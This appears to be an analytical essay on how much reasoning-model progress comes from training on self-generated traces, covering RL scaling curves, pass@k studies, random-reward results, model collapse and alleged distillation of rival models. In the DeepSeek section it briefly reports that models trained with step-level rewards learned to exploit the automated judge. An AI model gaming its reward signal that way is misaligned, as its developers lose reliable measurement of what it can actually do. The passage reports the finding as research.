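C is the compute used so far, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.25, has a ceiling of 0.61, and reaches the midpoint after 4,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The pass rate is 0.43 after 4,000 hours, 0.54 after 16,000 and 0.59 after 64,000. If an improvement raises B to 2, the model reaches 0.59 after 16,000 hours, a quarter of the compute. But the steeper curve is lower before the midpoint. After 1,000 hours, the pass rate is 0.27, compared with 0.32 on the original curve.

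Now suppose B stays at 1, but the original method has a ceiling of 0.52. After 16,000 hours, the method with the higher ceiling reaches 0.54. The original method can't reach that level with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. A takeoff model that measures all progress in multiples of compute can represent a faster approach to the ceiling, but no finite multiple can represent a higher ceiling.

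Khatri and colleagues found changes of both kinds. The best-measured change to the ceiling came from more precise arithmetic. In their setup, one group of chips generates the traces and another updates the model. The two groups run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update rule divides one probability by the other, and small errors in the ratio distort the learning. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers for the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This fix, which the Chinese company MiniMax had already described, required no new data or theory of learning.

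Changing the loss, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, also raised the ceiling. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that sets different upper and lower limits on how far each update can shift a token's probability. Two newer losses, GSPO and CISPO, reached a much higher ceiling. GSPO compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. CISPO limits how much weight a token can have in the update but still uses the tokens that reach the limit.

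Other changes mainly affected speed. Chips usually sit idle while one stage of training waits for another. PipelineRL reduces this idle time by sending each new version of the model to the chips that generate traces, even when they are partway through a batch. It approached a similar ceiling with much less compute. Three ways of scaling the rewards performed about the same. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the order of problems, penalties for long answers and several other popular adjustments also mostly change the speed.

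The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, which supports using the curve for stable recipes. The individual comparisons are less certain because they were first made at about 4,000 GPU-hours, where the ceiling has to be extrapolated. The researchers also warn that a method that leads at small compute budgets can fall behind at large ones, so a small ablation by outside researchers can favor the wrong method.

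In each of these runs, the model learned from its own traces, and Khatri and colleagues increased compute by making more passes over the same problems. Their curve can therefore be read as showing how much the model gains from more self-generated data while human-made data stays fixed. The gains shrink and eventually stop, at a level set by the method. Repairing the arithmetic raised that level by nine points without changing the problems. But those nine points measure what the method adds when self-generated data is already present. In the invented example of the four training runs, they correspond to the 35 points the method added with the model's own traces, rather than the 10 it added without them.

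Khatri and colleagues found that changing the loss and the numerical precision produced some of their clearest gains in the ceiling, the performance a model eventually reaches. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' summary of this line of work, that data mostly sets the ceiling and the training algorithm mostly sets the speed of learning. Li and colleagues count the loss and numerical precision as affecting speed. The evidence is against this division, which would have made it easier to split credit between data and methods.

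Tan and colleagues use a different formula, which Li and colleagues give as

log L(N, C) = E(N) − k(N) log C

N is the number of weights, C is compute, and L is a quantity that falls during training. The starting level E and the rate k both depend on model size. They fitted the formula to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and found that size, compute and data reuse interact, so a return on compute or reuse measured at one model size may not hold at another. Khatri and colleagues also found a substantially higher ceiling for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

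### When an algorithm is a matter of settings

DeepSeek compared GRPO, one of the best-known human innovations in reasoning training, with the older algorithm PPO. On the MATH benchmark, with a 16-billion-weight coding model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings. The gap nearly closed when the researchers raised one setting from 0.95 to 1.0. That setting controls how much PPO relies on its second network's running estimates of success rather than on the actual result. GRPO's main advantage over a well-tuned PPO is therefore that it takes fewer resources, because it doesn't need the second network or the extra tuning.

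In an ablation, GRPO would appear to improve accuracy a lot over badly tuned PPO but hardly at all over well-tuned PPO. Much of the published evidence on training methods may overstate the gains from new methods by comparing them with badly tuned baselines, because the inventors of a new method have more reason to tune it than to tune the old one.

DeepSeek also tried two established ideas that it didn't use. One was to reward each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step or judge it automatically, and models learned to exploit the judge. The other was the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used, which was difficult because the number of possible next tokens is enormous. A breakdown of R1's gain by ingredient would not include the research effort spent on these ideas.

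### Changes that belong to both sides

DAPO, which supplied Khatri and colleagues' starting loss, combines a new loss with a new rule for choosing questions. The rule removes any question whose traces all pass or all fail, since the model learns nothing from those under GRPO. Each update then uses only questions that can still change the model, which probably speeds up learning more than it raises the model's best performance.

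It is hard to say whether to credit DAPO's filter to human design or to the model's own data. People devised the rule, but the model's success rate determines which questions it removes from the training set. When Khatri and colleagues replaced DAPO's loss, they tested only the algorithm, not the filter. Someone who compared the complete versions of DAPO and GRPO would also credit the algorithm with the effect of data selection.

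Guha and colleagues found a similar overlap in their final comparison of small models. They averaged scores on 12 benchmarks, some of which they had held out while developing their dataset.

| Model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No reasoning training | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitated R1 | 42.9 |
| Skywork-7B | Started from the R1-distilled model, then reinforcement learning | 51.6 |
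| AceReason-7B | Started from the R1-distilled model, then reinforcement learning | 52.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitated QwQ-32B on 1.2 million examples | 55.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 9 or 10 points to the model that had imitated R1, so a model can still gain from its own traces after learning from a stronger one. But OpenThinker3-7B scored higher through imitation alone, with better-chosen questions, a different teacher and more examples. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because DeepSeek started from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B and Guha and colleagues started from the general one. Even so, better data and additional reinforcement learning seem to have produced similar improvements. The table doesn't include a model that learned from the better dataset and then went through reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the two gains add up.

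## Does a model's own data add ability, or bring out what it already had?

A model can improve in two ways by training on its own traces. It can learn to solve problems it could never solve before, or to solve reliably those it previously solved only now and then. Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy with one attempt per problem, which rises in both cases. If each round of training on self-generated data only makes existing successes more frequent, the gains end once those successes are reliable. For the gains to compound, each round must leave the model able to write correct traces for problems the previous version couldn't solve.

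### Giving each model 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell the two apart by letting each model attempt every problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then

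pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1, the usual measure, rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, so its pass@256 is over 99%. The trained model almost always solves the first but solves the second only 23% of the time, so its pass@256 is 61%. The model is far better on pass@1 but has nearly lost the ability to solve the second problem.

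Real models showed a milder version of this pattern. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
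| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the share the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5 points. Accuracy rose by 14.9 points in the first 150 training steps, 2.0 in the next 150 and 1.2 in the last 150. Over the same three stages, pass@256 fell by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.7 points.

In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than their base models when both had only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

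Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. Pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. The GRPO scores are from step 150, so these were short runs, which Khatri and colleagues warn can favor the wrong method. A model that had learned from R1's traces did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as currently practised mostly makes the model's existing ones more likely.

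Lucky guesses could distort the test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. A model whose answers vary widely gets more of these lucky hits, and reinforcement learning can reduce that variety. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that the final answers of some trained models became less varied even though their choice of individual tokens became more varied.

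Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing. They removed the AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and saw a similar trend. They also read the successful traces for the hardest problems in a set of grade-school word problems. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these, with at least one sound argument for 24 and 23 of them, respectively. The result was the same on coding benchmarks, where random guessing almost never passes a full set of program tests.

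Even so, making a model succeed more often at what it can already do can matter a great deal. A user with no verifier can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Greater reliability also lets a model complete longer tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the whole task in 0.08% of attempts, so even 256 attempts would usually fail. At 95% per step, it completes the task in 36% of attempts. A data loop could therefore extend what a model can do on long tasks for some time without teaching it any new step, but only until accuracy at each step neared 100%.

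### Longer training, more attempts and outside traces

RLVR has trouble with problems at the limit of a model's ability because the model learns nothing from a group of traces that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of 16 traces contains a correct one only about 6% of the time.

One response is to train for much longer. Nvidia researchers did this in a 2025 project called ProRL and reported that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Several of them later reported that its gains level off. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already been trained for 3,000 steps with ProRL. They continued training one copy with the usual 16 attempts per problem and another with 512. If the model solves a problem once in 256 tries on average, 512 attempts have about an 86% chance of including at least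 one correct trace.

| Attempts per problem | Further traces | Hours | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The copy with 16 attempts had nearly stopped improving, while the copy with 512 kept improving. Liu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits of RLVR come from the algorithm's design. If so, a human design choice restored the gains from self-generated data. But the added gain was only 1.3 points in mathematics, and it took 20 million traces, nearly four times as many as R1-Zero's whole run. These scores also come from single attempts, so they don't show whether the model could solve a wider range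 of problems.

Another response is to add outside solutions, as Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did in *RL-PLUS*. Each update combined the model's own attempts with a fixed set of outside solutions, and gave extra weight to correct steps to which the model assigned a low probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways and averaged its scores separately over six mathematics benchmarks and six coding and science benchmarks.

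| Training | Mathematics | Coding and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 23.6 |
| Imitation of outside solutions | 44.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO on its own traces | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| RL-PLUS | 53.4 | 48.8 |

Guha and colleagues' comparison of small models couldn't show whether gains from imitation and from reinforcement learning add up, but in this comparison they mostly overlap. In mathematics, training on outside solutions alone added 25.1 points and GRPO alone added 26.5, but doing one after the other added only 29.2. The Shapley method credits 15.3 of those points to GRPO on the model's own traces and 13.9 to the outside solutions. With RL-PLUS as the combined result, the credits are 17.9 and 16.5. The share for the model's own traces is about 52% either way, but it also includes what GRPO and the verifier contributed. RL-PLUS is itself a new method, so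 part of its extra 5.2 points over training in sequence should be credited to human design.

Imitating outside solutions cut the model's score on LeetCode, a set of programming problems, from 22.8 to 8.3, while GRPO lowered it only to 21.1. The solutions were more useful for widening the range of mathematics problems the model could solve. GRPO's advantage over the base model shrank as the number of attempts grew and reversed on some benchmarks, while RL-PLUS stayed ahead throughout.

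Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used far less outside help and aimed it at problems where the model generates too little useful data of its own. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then fine-tuned the model on teacher traces for 20 problems near its limits and trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models. Standard RLVR, without the teacher or the sorting, lowered it by 0.5 points.

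That average combines very different results. Cai and colleagues report that standard RLVR lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 by about 15 points but raised Qwen3-8B's by about 14. The Qwen3 result is evidence against a strict reading of Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because that model learned to solve more problems without a teacher.

Before the curriculum, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. Afterward, the models solved the problem in 226 of those cases, but failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned from R1's traces, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt, while the larger model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces solved 94.3%. The test settings probably cut off or misread many answers. On some of the newly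 solved problems, the model may therefore only have learned to answer in a form the test could read.

### Headroom and the edge of competence

Researchers can't easily settle this dispute with ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly which problems and methods were in their pretraining text. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore wrote all the training data themselves. They trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A typical problem states how the number of lions in one zoo depends on the number of elephants in another and asks for a total. Each problem has a known number of arithmetic operations, between 2 and 10 in the pretraining data.

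The researchers then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They tested the models with up to 128 attempts and counted an attempt as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the difficulty of the training problems. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only sometimes before GRPO. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved before.

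Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds ability when two conditions are met. Pretraining must not have covered the task heavily, and the training problems must be ones the model usually fails but sometimes solves. They argue that Yue and colleagues found no new ability because pretraining text already covers standard mathematics and coding so well.

This explains some of Yue and colleagues' results better than others. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96% of the MATH-500 problems in 256 attempts, which left almost no room for improvement. It could not solve 31% of the olympiad problems, and reinforcement learning didn't help it solve them. The training set may have had too small a share of problems at the edge of the model's ability.

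The new ability in these experiments was also limited in kind, since a problem with 14 operations needs only a longer chain of the same steps as one with 10. Reinforcement learning carried the skill from zoo problems to problems with the same logic in a different setting, such as schools and teachers, only if pretraining had included some simple examples from that setting. About 1% of the pretraining text was enough. In this setup, training on its own data could help a model combine what it had learned in pretraining in new ways, but could not make up for what pretraining had left out.

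The model also did better when it first went through another stage of ordinary training on problems close to the ones it would later practise in reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, the two stages together beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

The main difficulty in training a model repeatedly on its own data is the supply of suitable problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many, then measuring again as it improves. Problems that were once out of reach would become suitable. A person or program must keep supplying harder problems with answers that a verifier can check.

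### Gains from random rewards

Some of the gain from RLVR doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so a wrong trace was as likely to earn one as a correct trace. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards.

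This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. GRPO multiplies each trace's score  by the direction that would make the trace more likely. If the reward has nothing to do with the trace, then on average

E[  · ∇ log p ] = E[  ] · E[ ∇ log p ] = 0

since the scores in each group average zero. The gain must come from something other than information about which answers are right.

*Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute them to the cap on the size of each update. The cap cuts off some updates more than others, so the random updates no longer cancel out, and what remains strengthens habits the model already had, such as working through a problem in the style of computer code. A second group attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the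 first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group thinks the cap's effect is too small to carry a signal and credits the strength of the starting model, noting that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family.

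*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of the last account, reporting that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its experiments aren't contaminated, because its training problems come from datasets that Alibaba didn't list among the sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument covers only the training problems, and the test problems could still have been in the model's pretraining text.

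Experiments with OLMo 2 suggest how the starting model affects the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of the model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The model responded differently depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the random tokens. In another test, two versions of the model trained on identical traces with random rewards, and one changed more than the other. One explanation is that the prompt draws out useful behavior the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to make that behavior easier to use. The success of s1 and LIMO fits this explanation.

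For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards reproduced 74% of the gain from true ones, so that share of the gain doesn't show whether the model learned from its successes. The verifier's information added the remaining 7.7 points. In an ablation of the data, the full 29.1 points would still have counted as coming from self-generated traces, since the model wrote all the traces in both runs.

Results for the same model on MATH-500 also support this. Dong and colleagues report 43.6% for the base model, 84.4% after GRPO, and 80.4% for the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's standard training therefore produced a gain about 90% as large as GRPO's. The instruction-trained version isn't a neutral baseline, because it learned from a lot of other data, but the comparison shows how much a weak starting point can inflate the apparent gain.

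The doubt doesn't apply equally to every model or test. In the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which was held after Alibaba released the model. Dong and colleagues' results show how much ordinary GRPO also depends on the starting model. The table gives average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks.

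| Base model | Before training | After GRPO | After RL-PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 17.2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 14.3 | 17.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.0 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0 | 45.5 | 53.4 |

The large gains from GRPO alone are all in the family where random rewards work best. The same concern applies to Kim and colleagues' comparison of self-imitation with reinforcement learning, which used a small model from that family. R1-Zero's gain of 62 points on the 2024 AIME came from a different and much larger base model, so the 74% figure doesn't apply to it. However, the exam was already public when DeepSeek released that base model, so its problems could have been in the pretraining text.

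### Repeated rounds

The evidence for gains is weaker for later rounds of a loop than for the first. In the olympiad experiment, most of the gain came in the first 150 steps. The ProRL model barely improved after 3,000 steps until its developers changed the training recipe. Kim and colleagues' model, already trained with reinforcement learning, did no better on new questions after learning to imitate its own outputs. Cai and colleagues' models improved over three rounds, but each round included teacher traces.

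Self-play systems try to keep a model improving by having it write harder problems as it gets better. In Absolute Zero, the model is rewarded for proposing problems at the edge of its competence, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and the Python interpreter keeps the answers correct however hard the problems become.

R-Zero, a system from 2025, has no such check. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems and another, the Solver, attempts them. The most common answer among the Solver's attempts becomes the answer key. If the Solver gets an easy problem right 60% of the time and spreads its errors over many other answers, the vote will almost always be correct. On a harder problem, it might reach the right answer 25% of the time and make the same mistake 40% of the time. The mistake will then usually win the vote, and training will reinforce it. Li and colleagues cite R-Zero when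 they warn about this weakness of majority votes.

Repeated training on generated text can also narrow a model, even when the text contains no errors. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this effect, known as model collapse, in models trained on the output of earlier models. If one trace in a thousand uses a particular method, a sample of 1,000 traces has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A new model trained only on that sample may never use the method, in which case the next generation's data won't contain it either. These small losses accumulate over generations.

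RLVR has some protection against this because it adjusts an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, and because the verifier removes wrong answers. But the verifier doesn't reward variety, so a correct but unusual method can still disappear. The falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment is consistent with such a loss. Wu and colleagues likewise found that RLVR can make a model's existing successes more reliable but also make it lose access to other correct solutions.

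The usual reply to fears of model collapse is that keeping the original data in the mix prevents it, because collapse happens when generated text replaces that data. In the example above, keeping the original data would leave the rare method in every generation's training set. The outside solutions in RL-PLUS seem to have a similar effect, since the model that learned from them still outperformed the base model when both were given many attempts. Mixing in old data can preserve what a model could already do, but adding ability still takes harder problems with answers reliable enough to learn from.

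## What do undisclosed training recipes hide?

Researchers could run controlled experiments on small models because they chose the base model, the questions and the verifier. Outsiders can't do this with the leading closed models. To estimate the loop share, the fraction of past software progress that came from self-generated data, they have to compare a finished reasoning model with its apparent predecessor and credit part of the difference to traces the model wrote. The estimate is too high if something other than those traces widened the difference. It is too low if the predecessor had already learned from such traces, or if the analyst mistakes them for another kind of data.

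### Which model came before?

Epoch AI had to guess which models to pair for its estimate of a tenfold gain. It compared o3 with GPT-4o but thinks it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, a later model. If so, the difference between o3 and GPT-4o includes the improvements from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores about 18 points above GPT-4o. If a newer base model supplied 5 of those points, an analyst who credits half of the full difference to self-generated data would report 9 points, when the right answer is about 6.5, half of the remaining 13. The estimate could also be too low, if the developer started from a smaller and weaker base model to keep answers cheap.

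The pairing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rests mainly on Anthropic's description of 3.7 with extended thinking off as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That upgrade could include new pretraining text or fine-tuning data as well as reasoning training. In compute-equivalent gains, OpenAI's models improved more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude improved more on MATH. Different training recipes or a wrong guess about one of the pairs could explain this difference.

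Epoch AI could not run the calculation for most other families. It had too few Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models to fit a curve, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family.

### When the predecessor had already learned to reason

DeepSeek's models show how hidden training on model-generated data can make that data's share of the progress look too small. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an earlier version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on an older model, V2.5. DeepSeek then built the released R1 on V3. Analysts measure the released R1's gains against V3, so they miss the reasoning V3 had already learned from the early R1.

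If the early R1's traces had raised V3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by a hypothetical 3 points, the full gain from reasoning training would be 9.6 points, and the measured gain of 6.6 would leave out almost a third of it. DeepSeek's own AIME figures for R1-Zero avoid this problem if V3 learned from the early R1 only after pretraining, because they start from V3's base model.

Closed developers could easily be doing the same on a larger scale, because they have had their own strong reasoning models since 2024. If OpenAI used o3's traces to train the base of a later model, an outsider would attribute the benefit to better pretraining.

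### What developers say about model-written data

Developers that release their models for download disclose the most about training, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Microsoft for phi-4. Li and colleagues found the same stages in the public reports on DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K1.5, Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. These stages are fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, distillation from other models, and reinforcement learning with some variant of GRPO.

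The balance between those stages varies a lot among developers. Some begin with a teacher's traces to get a quick start and then apply reinforcement learning. Others fine-tune briefly and rely mostly on reinforcement learning. A few skip the teacher, which makes them depend more on their questions and verifiers. According to Li and colleagues, many public reports still leave out where each sample came from, which version of the verifier checked it, how much compute the developer used, and whether anyone looked for test questions in the training data.

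Closed developers disclose less. OpenAI gave no breakdown for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat research, said in September that Anthropic has seen improvements from distilling its own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic made both remarks while accusing other companies of distilling Claude, and gave no amount in either. The first also concerns data passing from a large model to a small one, whereas a data loop needs one generation's traces to help train a better generation.

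### Traces from a rival's model

If an analyst assumes that a developer's own model wrote its training traces when a rival's model did, the analyst will overestimate how much progress came from self-generated data. Anthropic alleged in a February 2026 post that three Chinese companies trained on traces from Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it.

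| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against written criteria, and replacement answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

According to Anthropic, Claude did nearly every job in a training recipe. Some DeepSeek prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces reasoning traces in bulk. Others had Claude grade responses, making it a verifier for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. If that is right, the accused developers could truthfully describe the last stage of training as the model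 learning from its own attempts, even though the problems and rewards came from Claude.

We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they helped. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are few next to the millions of traces in R1-Zero's training, but a few thousand good traces gave R1's base model most of R1-Zero's gain on AIME. A modest number of well-chosen exchanges could therefore help a lot, but could also add almost nothing to a model that had already learned the same habits. Anthropic's post gives no dates for the DeepSeek campaign, which may have come after R1.

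US security agencies made the direct claim about R1 seven months later. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, beginning by late 2024, and that DeepSeek's campaigns helped train both V3 and R1. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies also say Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable for Kimi K3.

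Billions of tokens is a tiny amount compared with V3's pretraining text. But training on a set of R1 samples of about that size improved a Qwen model more than reinforcement learning on its own attempts did.

If the claim about R1 is true, it weakens the public evidence for self-generated data, since much of that evidence concerns R1. R1-Zero's gain would still count, because any teacher traces in the base model were there before reinforcement learning began, when the model still scored poorly. But those traces might explain why the base model improved so much with training.

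Several of the accused companies have given no public answer. None of the three had responded when TechInformed reported the February allegations. OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and DeepSeek had not commented on those either, according to Liu's CNN report *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). In September, Moonshot declined to comment on a further accusation from Anthropic, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not reply to requests made outside business hours.

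China's government has answered for them. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates a statement in which the ministry calls the agencies' claims baseless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The ministry also says that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. If so, an analyst also can't assume that an American model generated the traces it was trained on. Engadget reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

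In its September accusation, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and passed off the replies as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on the replies. If so, the training data would combine ordinary users' problems with Claude's responses, while Moonshot's records would show conversations with its own product.

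Outsiders disagree about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A day later, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

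One piece of public evidence about K3's training is its habit of calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt found that it did so in a significant share of responses, according to a Russian-language article (The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). Training on Claude's replies would produce this habit, but so might training on web pages where people have posted conversations with Claude. Either way, the habit doesn't show how much of this data K3 was trained on or how the data affected its abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot presented K3 on July 16, so any traces from the released Fable 5 probably entered during the last stages of training.

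The accusers are not neutral. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the allegations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request records and, in some cases, other firms' observations, but others can't check most of this evidence. Still, the claims come from several organizations with separate access to the traffic, and the method they describe is cheap and known to work. It is reasonable to assume that some teacher traces went into some of these models, but not to put a number on it.

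The allegations also extend to Qwen, the model family used in many of the small experiments. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to operators linked to Alibaba and says its purpose was to improve Qwen. The claim comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the Qwen experiments used Qwen2.5 models, which predate that activity, so this claim doesn't affect them.

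### Model-written text and test questions on the web

Pretraining text increasingly includes pages that a language model wrote, as DeepSeek's did. This can happen without anyone planning it, because users post a model's answers online, crawlers collect them, and they end up in the next training set.

The direction of the error depends on whose model wrote the pages. If OpenAI pretrains a new model on pages that ChatGPT wrote, that is self-generated data, but an analyst will almost certainly count it as human text and underestimate the loop share. If DeepSeek pretrains on the same pages, they work like weak teacher traces. The base model sees worked solutions in a stronger model's style, and reinforcement learning later makes that style more frequent. An analyst may think the model discovered the style by itself and overestimate the loop share. The developers with the most users probably find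 the most of their own text on the web, so the underestimate is likely to be greatest for the leading developers.

Filtering by eye won't remove this influence. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model picked up a teacher model's traits from training data that showed no visible sign of them. They therefore want developers to record where each sample came from instead of describing the dataset as a whole.

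Test questions can reach the training text by the same route. The earlier experiments on Qwen showed how much this can inflate the gain from reinforcement learning on an old exam. If a base model has seen a question and its answer, further training may only make it more likely to recall them, but the analyst credits the improvement to the model's traces. Contamination therefore usually makes the loop share look too large. It would make the share look too small if the predecessor could already recall the answers, leaving little to gain.

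Some newer models can also search the web during a test, and Li and colleagues cite work in which search agents retrieved material close to the benchmark's own answers. Such retrieval raises recent models' scores in a way unrelated to their training.

### Human work and compute behind the data

A count of training tokens can hide most of the human contribution. Suppose an expert spends a week building an environment in which a model has to repair a faulty program, and the model then makes 1,000 attempts. The model wrote nearly all the training tokens, but it would have learned nothing from its attempts without the environment the expert built.

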